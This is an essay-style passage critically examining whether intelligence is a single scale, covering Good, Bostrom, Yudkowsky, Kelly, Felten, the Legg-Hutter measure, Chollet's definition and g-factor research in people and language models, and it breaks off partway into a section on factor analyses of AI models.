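# The limits of picturing superintelligence as "twice as smart as Einstein"

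## The picture of superintelligence as a scaled-up genius

In writing about artificial intelligence, superintelligence means an intellect far more able than any human's. People usually imagine one by starting from human genius. They take the difference between an ordinary person and Albert Einstein, extend it in the same direction, and ask what a mind twice or a thousand times as far along would do. Some expect it to cure cancer, others to cause human extinction. This picture depends on an inference, the single-scale argument: intelligence is one quantity, machines can have far more of it than people have, and so machines will achieve correspondingly more.

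### Where the picture comes from

I. J. Good, a British mathematician and colleague of Alan Turing, stated the idea in its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later authors usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Shorter quotations leave out this condition, but *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, in Scientific American, includes it.

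Good's definition compares the machine with people one activity at a time, without using a scale. A machine that wins every comparison is ahead no matter how the activities are weighted. This relation is called dominance, which means that one system is at least as good as another at every task considered and better at some. Good also thought that machines and people had different strengths. In a remark included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he gives machines the advantage in speed and accuracy of routine calculation, and people the advantage in imagination.

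In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, wrote that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. The diagram he drew in his lectures put mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein close together near the left of a line that continued far to the right. He placed Einstein near the village idiot because all human brains share nearly the same design. Far to the right he put "Jupiter brains", which are computers the size of a planet, and the galactic minds of science fiction, though he admitted that fiction is not evidence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told him that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

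Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, once put numbers on such a line. His introduction to superintelligence, which also circulates as *What is superintelligence?* (2016), puts Einstein at 200, the average person at 100, the village idiot at 60, a chimp at 30 and a rat at 10. He added in capitals that IQ does not actually work this way. He used the figures to illustrate how quickly AI might pass through the human range, and it would be unfair to treat them as his estimates. Still, they place Einstein 100 points above the average person, who is only 90 above a rat. That spacing is much closer to Hofstadter's than to Yudkowsky's, and drawing a line does not show which of the two is right.

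The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the picture to a wide public in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes his definition of superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Like Good's, this definition compares intellects domain by domain. But the paper also quotes a passage that places a machine on a single scale, where it passes a "human baseline", matches the combined intellect of humanity, and then goes on to a vastly higher level. The passage assumes what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the linear model, on which all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. They point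 out that talk of exponential growth in intelligence also depends on this model, since without such an ordering there is nothing to put on the vertical axis of the graph. In The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who rejects the picture, describes Bostrom's diagram as a continuum from mice up to Einstein and on to a nearly omniscient AI.

Public talk of superintelligence has since added multiples of human ability. Masayoshi Son, head of SoftBank, one of the largest investors in OpenAI, told CNBC in June 2026 that once each model generates the next, the result is "going to be exponentially smarter than all of us", as Asianet Newsable reported in *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner*. According to a Romanian report on the same interview, Income Magazine's *Şeful SoftBank spune că următorul model OpenAI este proiectat de inteligenţa artificială*, he expects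 AI to surpass people in 70 to 80 per cent of fields within a few years, and perhaps to be ten times better than an average person in many of them. By October he was using a larger number. When a podcast host reminded him that he had once spoken of AI ten thousand times smarter than people, Son replied that a thousand times was beyond doubt, however one defined it, as Wallstreetcn reported in *软银CEO孙正义最新访谈*.

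But a multiple depends on the definition. "Ten times better in a field" could mean ten times the output at some job, whereas "a thousand times smarter" has no such meaning without a unit. "Exponentially" describes the shape of a growth curve, not an amount.

A more modest version of this picture imagines more geniuses rather than a greater one. In *The Einstein AI model*, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, paraphrases a forecast from an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Within a year or two, a "country of Einsteins" in a data centre would be working to compress a century of discoveries into five to ten years. This forecast does not require any mind to be more intelligent than Einstein. Wolf doubts that it will come true.

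### Intelligence, knowledge, capability and power

The picture conflates intelligence, knowledge, capability and power. Intelligence is the general ability to learn and to work things out. Knowledge is what a mind or a record already holds. Capability is reliable success at a particular task, and power is the ability to change the world. The four usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse, but each can exist largely without the others. A gifted child who has never had a lesson is intelligent, though she knows little, has no trade and has no authority over anyone. An encyclopaedia contains knowledge but can't use it. A pocket calculator does arithmetic better than any person and can do nothing else. The heir to a controlling stake in a large company can close a factory even if he is dull, ignorant and unskilled.

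Yudkowsky drew part of this distinction when readers objected to his diagram. In the comment thread *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* at Overcoming Bias, he asked them to imagine two identical Einsteins with the same education up to the age of 23, when one is thrown into a lunatic asylum and the other remains free to do physics and write letters. On a graph of accomplishments, the free man ranks far above the other. Yudkowsky wanted his line to measure what he called the generator, which both men have and which produces accomplishments when circumstances allow.

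That is reasonable to measure, but a longer line then doesn't show how much gets accomplished, since the twin in the asylum is as intelligent as Einstein and publishes nothing.

Intelligence is distinct from both knowledge and capability. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study of AI that improves itself, Toby Ord (2026) remarks that an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It would still have to perform experiments, and an opponent could still beat it at a sufficiently unbalanced game. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on IQ tests, and that nobody should conclude from this that the models can cope with the world as flexibly as people do. In people, skill at IQ test puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities, but the same need not be true of a machine.

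The largest leap is from intelligence to power. Hoel notes in passing that people with high IQs do not run the world. The gorilla comparison, which concerns whole species, suggests that intelligence does bring power. Bostrom (2009) makes the underlying argument explicit in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He argues that humanity owes its position to its brains, not its muscles or teeth, because brains made possible complex social organisation and the accumulation of technical, economic and scientific advances. This is hard to deny, but accumulation depends on knowledge and time. *Homo sapiens* had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before it became as dominant as it is now. The gorilla comparison gives good grounds for thinking that intelligence was necessary for human power, but it does not show how much power a further increase in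 intelligence would bring, or how quickly.

The meaning of "intelligence" can also shift within a single argument. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's book uses three quite different conceptions of intelligence without settling on one. When the meaning shifts, an author may show that machines will be more intelligent in one sense and wrongly conclude that they will be more intelligent in another.

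### The argument in five premises

None of these writers lays the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it has five premises.

1. Minds can be ranked on one scale of intelligence.
2. Distances and multiples on that scale mean something.
3. The scale extends far above the human range, which is narrow.
4. More intelligence yields correspondingly more achievement in any domain.
5. AI is moving up the scale fast.

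The conclusion is that soon after AI reaches human level, it becomes transformative, meaning that it changes the economy or society as much as the industrial revolution did.

The word "soon" comes mostly from the third and fifth premises combined. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) gives an example. Suppose AI reaches the level of a mouse in 2020 and of a chimp in 2030. If the whole human range is a sliver of the line, AI could reach an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. Alexander wrote that he had found this argument really convincing when he first heard it.

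The numbers from his earlier introduction give a different result for the same case, with the rat standing in for the mouse. AI has climbed from 10 to 30 in ten years, and at two points a year it reaches the average human in 2065 and Einstein in 2115. Both sets of figures are invented, so neither date is useful as a forecast. Both cases put the animals and people in the same order and assume steady progress. Only the spacing differs, and it changes the time between reaching the average human and reaching Einstein from a day to half a century.

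So the argument depends on the second premise more than it seems to. "Narrow", "far above" and "fast" all refer to distance, and a ranking alone gives no distances. If we know only that the chimp comes before the average person and Einstein after, we cannot state the third and fifth premises in the form above. A reader at Overcoming Bias noticed this in 2008. He wrote that everyone can agree on the order of the points, but asked whether Einstein was 20 per cent smarter than him, three times smarter or ten times smarter. Any of these answers could be correct on some scale of intelligence. A contributor to *Superintelligence 5*, from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, ran into the same difficulty. A person who ran at ten times the speed would presumably find a fact on the internet ten times faster, but it is not obvious what it would mean to multiply the quality of someone's thinking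 by ten.

The fourth premise links a position on the line to effects in the world. Bostrom comes close to asserting it in a 2009 essay, where he calls human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of civilisation. If that is right, adding brain power speeds everything up. If something else is the limit, as it might be in medicine or in building power stations, more intelligence runs into a bottleneck, an input or step that holds back the whole result however much the others improve.

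### Who needs which premises

Son's claim needs all five, including the second in its strongest form, since "a thousand times" is meaningless unless ratios are meaningful. Yudkowsky's diagram requires less because it uses no multiples, though its distances must still mean something, or placing the mouse and Einstein close together would convey nothing. Yudkowsky has since moved away from the single line, and he and his co-author Nate Soares now deny that intelligence is a scalar, a quantity that one number describes completely.

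Good doesn't need the first two premises. His machine is better than people at every intellectual activity, so he doesn't have to rank minds in general, and the explosion runs through a single activity, the design of machines. He does need a restricted version of the fourth premise, that each machine can design a better designer than itself without the gains petering out. If that holds, the fifth premise follows from the feedback and doesn't have to be inferred from a trend.

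Ord has worked out how far such reasoning can go without an agreed measure. He grants that there is no consensus on what intelligence is, and that even if we agreed on how to rank all AI systems, we would still have to decide which numbers to assign them. The same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on the logarithm of that measure. But if capability grows without limit by some finite date on the first measure, it does so by the same date on the second. Ord calls two measures "similar" when unbounded growth on either implies unbounded growth on the other, and his condition for unbounded growth by a finite date holds across all similar measures. Whether growth is faster than exponential does depend on the measure, as he notes, and some measures are not similar to each other.

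Ord describes a recent model by Tom Davidson and colleagues that leaves intelligence out of the calculation. In it, AI already does research as well as a person, and the quantity that grows is its efficiency in using computing power. The supply of research labour then grows explosively, while each AI researcher stays as intelligent as before.

Others replace the third premise with a claim that doesn't require placing intelligence on a single line. Bostrom thinks people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" and filled that niche because they got there first (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*). An older website makes the same case under the heading *plenty of room above us*: human ability is not a natural plateau, because accidents such as the slow firing of neurons and the width of the birth canal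 helped to set it. One can accept this separately for memory, speed and mathematical reasoning without deciding how to combine them. Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to their book. They write that an AI strongly superior on only one or two dimensions might have a decisive advantage, and point to human groups that exploited relatively small leads in science, technology and strategic planning.

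The technology writer Kevin Kelly has a well-known list of five objections to superhuman AI, which Hoel reproduces. The first is that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. This is a strong answer to Son but has very little force against Good, because a machine that outdoes everybody at everything is smarter than humans however the different abilities are weighted. Kelly's last objection, that intelligence is only one factor in progress, applies to the fourth premise. It is nearly as much of a problem for writers who have given up the single scale as for those who keep it, because they too have to show that being much better at thinking, in whatever respects they choose, gets a great deal done.

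## Whether minds can be ranked on one scale

A scale of intelligence must rank one of any two minds above the other or rank them as equal. The first premise of the single-scale argument is that all minds, including those of animals and machines, can be compared in this way.

Kevin Kelly argues against ranking minds on a single scale in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his site The Technium. He complains that technical people treat intelligence like loudness, as a single quantity that rises from a small animal to a genius and could keep rising. He names eight animals, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and points out that nobody has the evidence to rank them by intelligence. Zoologists have many tests for many kinds of cognition, but no single measure that covers them all. In his example, a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand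 acorns, which no person could do, though it is dim in other ways. He therefore calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

He also argues from evolution that there is no ladder of intelligence. Every species alive today has three billion years of successful reproduction behind it, so there is no evolutionary ladder with people at the top. His conclusion doesn't follow, because equally evolved species can still be ranked on a particular trait, as cheetahs and tortoises can on speed. The list of animals is better evidence, but it shows only that nobody has yet found a common measure of intelligence. A defender of the premise can reply that people could feel temperature before they could measure it.

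### Tasks and weights

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score for intelligence faces a problem better measurement would not solve. Whoever builds the score has to divide cognitive work into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on all of them and combine the results into one number. Other people could make these choices differently with equally good reasons. If one scoring model rates a system at 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give a very different result.

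A small example with invented scores out of 100 shows how this happens.

| System | Mathematics | Physical reasoning | Long projects | Average, equal weights | Average, weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | 30 | 55 | 71 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D | 97 | 70 | 65 | 77 | 85 |

System A is brilliant at mathematics and poor at the other two tasks, while B is passable at all three. With equal weights, B leads 60 to 55. Someone who thinks mathematics is the purest test of intelligence, and gives it 60 per cent of the weight, puts A ahead 71 to 60. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, the order changes when mathematics gets about 42 per cent, even though neither system's performance has changed.

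Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the builder divides up the tasks. Suppose she splits mathematics into algebra and geometry, and each system gets its old mathematics score on both. With four equally weighted tasks, A now leads by 65 to 60. The ranking also depends on the rule for combining scores. If each system's total is its worst score, A gets 30 and B gets 60. Chilson and Schwitzgebel mention a milder version of this rule, in which serious incompetence at an important type of task limits the total, however well the system does elsewhere.

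One way to choose the weights is to base them on what people are good at or care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this arguably unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and humans have peculiar weaknesses too, such as a tiny working memory, slow arithmetic and a tendency to forget what they have learned. Human plans also work only in a narrow range of places. Almost all of them would fail in the deep sea or interstellar space, and people would seem incompetent if judged by a dolphin's standards.

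This is a good argument against a general scale of intelligence, but a weaker one against scales made for a particular purpose. An employer who needs someone to run long projects has reason to weight long projects heavily, and for her B is better than A. Likewise, someone who wants to know how AI will affect human affairs can reasonably give most weight to the tasks those affairs depend on. Chilson and Schwitzgebel leave room for such scales, since they treat general intelligence as relative to the goals and environments of interest. They rule out a ranking that holds regardless of which goals and environments those are.

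They propose replacing the single scale with a distinction between familiar and strange intelligence. An intelligence is more familiar the more it resembles ours, either in what it does or in the processes it uses to do it. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's, and they think AI is the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far. AI combines superhuman and subhuman performance, sometimes within one domain.

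Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main illustration is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gets the label wrong. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite these experiments against critics who have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. People also make absurd mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. If intelligence has many dimensions, mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle reveals a blind spot and little about the program's other abilities, whereas on a single scale the program would have to rank far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the same reasoning in their warning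 about IQ scores.

The distinction also affects the forecast that AI will become transformative soon after it reaches human level. On a single scale, a machine must pass through our level to get above it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that intelligence has no well-defined top or human-level point. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who expects "savant systems" that far exceed people in some respects and fall short in others. Such a system might never be broadly humanlike, so anyone waiting for a humanlike phase as a warning could miss AI becoming transformative.

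### Dominance

System D, in the last row of the table, dominates A and B because it scores higher than both on all three tasks. It therefore ranks above them with equal weights, with weights of 60, 20 and 20, and with any others, as long as none is negative. Splitting mathematics in two or judging each system by its worst score doesn't change this. A and B each beat the other on at least one task, so an advocate of either can put it ahead of the other by giving all the weight to a task it wins.

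Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used this idea against Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He separated two claims that Kelly combines, that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Felten left the first claim open but denied that the second follows from it. His example was centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, accurate hitting and several other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is far better at the position than Felten because each is far better at every one of those skills.

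A machine could still be superhuman even if minds can't all be ranked on one scale, because calling it superhuman compares it only with us. But Felten thinks that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, in one respect after another, rather than at a single moment. They had already begun to do so when he wrote.

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky make a similar reply in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It. They agree that intelligence isn't a simple scalar, that more intelligence may not always bring more power, and that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus. But they point out that animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, yet humans still far outclass chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and us.

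The chimpanzee comparison shows that one species can be far ahead of another even when ability is complicated and many-sided. The leading species needs a large lead on the tasks that give it control, but it doesn't have to be better at everything. If Kelly is right about acorns, people aren't better than even squirrels at everything, yet squirrels can't stop people from cutting down the wood. We know which tasks gave humans control because we know how things turned out. For AI, someone has to pick those tasks in advance, and the chimpanzee comparison doesn't show how.

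Kelly would object that D can't be built in practice. He writes that designers can't optimise everything at once, so a general-purpose mind will always lose to specialists, and "no one entity will do all we do better". He compares this to the industrial revolution. Machines as a class can outdo any individual's physical feats, but after two hundred years no single machine beats an average person at everything physical.

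The trade-off he describes is real, but it holds between designs with similar resources. A machine can be better than a person at both mathematics and planning without being the best possible at either, and it may have far more computing power. It can also call on specialised programs as needed, so the difference between one machine and a class of machines matters less for mental work than for lifting and running. Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a more cautious reason for doubting that a system like D will appear. They expect people to keep some strengths of their own as long as machines are built differently from them, even if those machines are extremely proficient across the work that academics value.

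Most definitions of superintelligence allow for a few such exceptions. Bostrom's covers "virtually all domains of interest". Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, likewise require superhuman ability across "virtually all tasks and domains". As a minimum, they suggest a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. Even with a minimum this high, a single exception can matter a great deal if the other tasks depend on it.

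Suppose a research project involves ten tasks and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A human researcher gets each task right 85 per cent of the time. A machine gets nine of them right 99 per cent of the time, but succeeds only 5 per cent of the time at the tenth, checking whether a result is real. The machine has the higher average success rate, 89.6 per cent to 85. But if failures are independent, the researcher completes about 20 per cent of projects and the machine fewer than 5 per cent. So "virtually all" must include the tasks on which the rest depend, not just a large majority of tasks.

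The same example shows why the exception gives limited comfort. If the researcher does the checking and the machine does everything else, they complete about 78 per cent of projects, far more than either could alone. If engineers then raise the machine's own checking to 99 per cent, it completes about 90 per cent without her. Felten's gradual overtaking, skill by skill, could therefore produce a sudden change in what machines achieve unaided. Even after passing people at nine skills, they might complete few projects alone until they pass people at the tenth.

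Ranking by dominance requires no weights, but someone must still choose which tasks to include. A reader of Felten's Princeton CITP post raised this problem by asking whether we know the components of intelligence as well as we know those of playing centre field. We don't, and the choice of tasks can change the ranking. If the table had a fourth column for recognising smells, and B did better there than D, D would no longer dominate B.

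The more tasks two minds are compared on, the less likely it is that one dominates the other by winning all of them. If two systems are equally likely to win any given task and the results are independent, the chance that one of them wins everything is one in four with three tasks and one in 512 with ten. The more strongly abilities rise and fall together, the higher those chances are.

### The Legg-Hutter score

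A more ambitious approach is to include every task there could be and look for weights that don't depend on human tastes. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter attempted this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others, and distilled them into the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this into a formula, now known as the Legg-Hutter score:

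Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which may be a program, an animal or a person. It acts, and the environment μ responds with an observation and a reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, two coins are tossed and the agent earns a reward for guessing the number of heads. It should always guess one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter fix the rules so that the total never exceeds 1. E is the set of all such environments whose behaviour, including any randomness, a computer program can describe. Σ means adding up the results for all of them, and Υ is the score.

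Each environment's weight depends on its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine, an idealised computer able to run any program. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

Legg and Hutter justify the preference for simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. They give a more complicated formula that fits the same four numbers but makes the next one 58. The four numbers don't rule out 58, but we regard people who answer 10 as having understood the question.

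Without a preference for some environments over others, there might be no ranking at all. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, all methods of search or learning do equally well when we average their results over every possible problem with equal weight. Critics cited the theorem against Legg and Hutter's score. Legg and Hutter answered that it doesn't apply because they do not weight environments equally. This is a fair reply, but it means that the ranking depends on the weights, not just on the inclusion of every task.

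The resulting order is sensible at the bottom. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played world-class chess, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learning program ranks above it. The program records which actions have led to reward after which observations, takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it learns simple regularities in almost any environment.

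AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, is the upper limit of the scale. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. It starts by giving each hypothesis the weight used in the score, revises these probabilities as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected total reward. By construction, no agent can have a higher score. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI has the best weighted average without being the best in every environment, and that a more specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests.

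No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only asymptotically, so any practical test has to approximate it.

The best-known attempt at a universal scale of intelligence, by Legg and Hutter, has a definite top but no known position for Einstein or anyone else. They write that much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses, and they wonder whether people would score all that highly compared with some learning algorithms. They say that finding out would take experiments.

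### The choice of reference machine

The score also depends on the reference machine, which works much like a programming language. A program that is short in one language may be long in another, so changing the machine changes which environments count as simple. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that this could alter the relative intelligence of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines were simple.

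Switching machines changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can imitate another by running an interpreter, a program of fixed length. For pure prediction this is harmless. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when an ideal predictor works on a sequence that follows a definite rule, a change of machine alters the number of its errors only by a constant. But a difference of only 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million, and an agent, unlike a predictor, has to live with the results of its actions. If its starting assumptions lead it to expect harm from an action, it may never try that action and find out that it was safe.

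Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of reference machine. For an AIXI built on one machine, there is an environment in which its first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Another reference machine can give this environment 99.9 per cent of the total weight. Under that weighting, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action scores at least 0.999, however foolishly it acts afterwards.

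Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any strategy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the top of the scale. Although Hutter co-invented the measure, they concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

Another of their theorems implies that no agent dominates any other if every computable task counts. For any two agents that behave differently, some computable environment leads them to the point where their choices first diverge, then rewards one choice forever and punishes the other forever. Another environment does the opposite. System D therefore does not dominate B when all these environments count. Felten's reply to Kelly works only for a limited list of tasks. The list can be long, but someone has to leave out the environments designed to punish competence.

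The defence that nobody would choose such a perverse reference machine requires saying what a natural one would be, which is difficult. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. They describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to identify a preferred set of machines by how easily each can simulate the others. It failed because the mathematical equilibrium he was looking for does not exist. Another suggestion is to accept only machines for which a short interpreter exists on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard.

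Others reject the weights for a different reason. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across many environments, but not using Occam's razor to weight those environments. If Occam's razor doesn't justify the weights, the Legg-Hutter score is another Model X, though an unusually elegant one.

The score may still be useful, because the proofs show only that some reference machines reverse the order of agents, and ordinary ones may not. The crude learner probably scores higher than Deep Blue on any machine a programmer would consider sensible. But calling a machine sensible means judging which environments matter, and the formula was meant to avoid such judgements.

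Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, now make more modest use of the score. They describe a continuum of intelligence from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI, and say that their use of the score "is not literal". They use it to clarify what happens as one judges systems on ever larger classes of tasks. For readers who find the class of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks of present and future human interest. A strict restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they also offer a softer version that uses probabilities. They grant that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and that real systems may have uneven profiles when compared with people. Their working definition of superintelligence is the one about virtually all tasks, a relaxed form of dominance.

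### Skill or the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks, and he would rank systems by that rather than by performance. The measure takes account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience, and how far the tasks differ from what it has already met. Skill is only the output of this process, and with unlimited built-in knowledge or practice, a designer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that can barely generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases the measure as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure needed to acquire them.

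Measuring intelligence by learning efficiency instead of skill can reverse a ranking, even when everyone agrees on the tasks. Suppose two systems with the same starting knowledge learn a new kind of puzzle. One solves 90 per cent of the puzzles after ten million examples, and the other solves 70 per cent after fifty examples. A customer with puzzles to solve would want the first system, but the second is very probably more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because it learned most of the skill from a tiny fraction of the experience.

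Chollet differs most from Legg and Hutter over a machine that learns nothing, such as an impossibly large table that lists the right action for every situation an agent might meet. Legg and Hutter say they do not care whether an agent succeeds by a clever algorithm or by such a table. Leike and Hutter's proofs show that an agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum by memorising what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period. The table is not intelligent by Chollet's definition, because its designer put in all the answers beforehand.

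The two definitions overlap. An agent that learns quickly collects more reward, so the Legg-Hutter score also favours fast learners. Legg and Hutter object only to counting the resources an agent uses, such as computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. Chollet is concerned with built-in knowledge and experience, not brain size, so the rat is not a counterexample to his view.

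Chollet holds that intelligence is always tied to a scope of application, so he does not claim that his measure avoids the choice of tasks. He thinks researchers should compare general AI with human intelligence and give it basic knowledge similar to what humans start with. That makes his measure openly human-centred, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would count against it as an account of intelligence in general. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue, one speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole of such a broad notion reduces to it.

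Chollet's ranking and a ranking by skill are useful for predicting different effects of AI. A system that needs a million times more practice than a person would rank low on Chollet's measure, but it may still outperform people at every task for which practice is available, and it can transform those kinds of work. Its inefficiency starts to matter when the task is new and examples are scarce.

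## Evidence for a general factor in people and in AI models

If abilities are correlated, a person or model that does well on one set of tasks will tend to do well on most others, so the choice of tasks and weights matters less. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people for more than a century. Since 2023, researchers have looked for it in AI models with the same statistical methods, and their findings are the best evidence for a single scale of intelligence.

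### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and shape puzzles. A correlation of 1 means that one score determines the other exactly, while a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other.

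Spearman proposed that all the tests draw on one underlying quantity, which he called g, for general factor. His model of a person's score on any test is:

score = λ × g + s

Psychologists first rescale the scores and g so that each has an average of 0 and a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. λ is the test's loading, which is how strongly its score depends on g. The last term, s, is the part of the score specific to that test, including luck on the day. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with g and with one another, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and g accounts for a share of each test's variance equal to its loading squared. For example, two tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.6 correlate at 0.48, and g accounts for 64 per cent of the variance in the first and 36 per cent in the second.

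*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a review of this research, reports that a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in scores across a battery of tests. This dimension is the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures more of the variance than any other. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the narrower ones beneath them account for the rest. People's g scores also help predict their education, job performance and health.

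Krakauer also cites Johnson and colleagues (2004), who found that the g factors extracted from independently assembled test batteries correlate above 0.95. This means that people rank in nearly the same order on different reasonable batteries. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection that equally plausible scoring models give very different results therefore has little force when comparing people with each other.

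### Correlation without a single cause

A strong general factor can arise even if the brain has no single general ability. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same correlations appear if the mind consists of many small, independent elements, later called bonds, and each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 bonds and each test uses a random half. Any two tests then share about 250 of their 500 bonds, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. In a battery of ten such tests, the first principal component accounts for about 55 per cent of the variance, which is well within the range found in people, even though no bond is more general than any other.

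Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006, the mutualism model, in which separate abilities help one another grow. A child who reads well picks up more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier. Each ability has its own limit and gets a boost from the others. If there are only two abilities, their limits are unrelated and vary equally across the population, and each gets a boost equal to a quarter of the other's level, the two abilities end up correlating at about 0.47.

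On both accounts, g is a fair summary of test results but does not cause them. If g were a physical property such as the efficiency of nerve cells, as the psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested, then raising it would improve every ability at once. An engineer who wanted to build a machine with more g would instead have to add bonds or improve the separate abilities, and g would rise as a result.

The human evidence is also too narrow to support the single-scale argument, because g describes how members of one species differ. Nearly every adult can follow a conversation or find a cup in an untidy kitchen. These skills take a great deal of intelligence, but they contribute little to g because people differ so little in them. A factor found in one group also may not apply to another. Among people, long arms go with long legs, so a "size factor" would account for much of the variance in limb measurements.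 That factor would be no use for describing a gibbon, whose arms are longer than its legs. Researchers have reported a general factor in mice too, but a factor that ranks mice and a factor that ranks people don't combine into one scale that covers both species.

### Factor analyses of AI models

In the AI version of this research, models take the place of people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scoring rules, take the place of mental tests. An early analysis of 29 language models, in 2023, found three related factors instead of one. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the largest factor, comprehension, accounted for 33 per cent of the variance that the tests shared and correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size.

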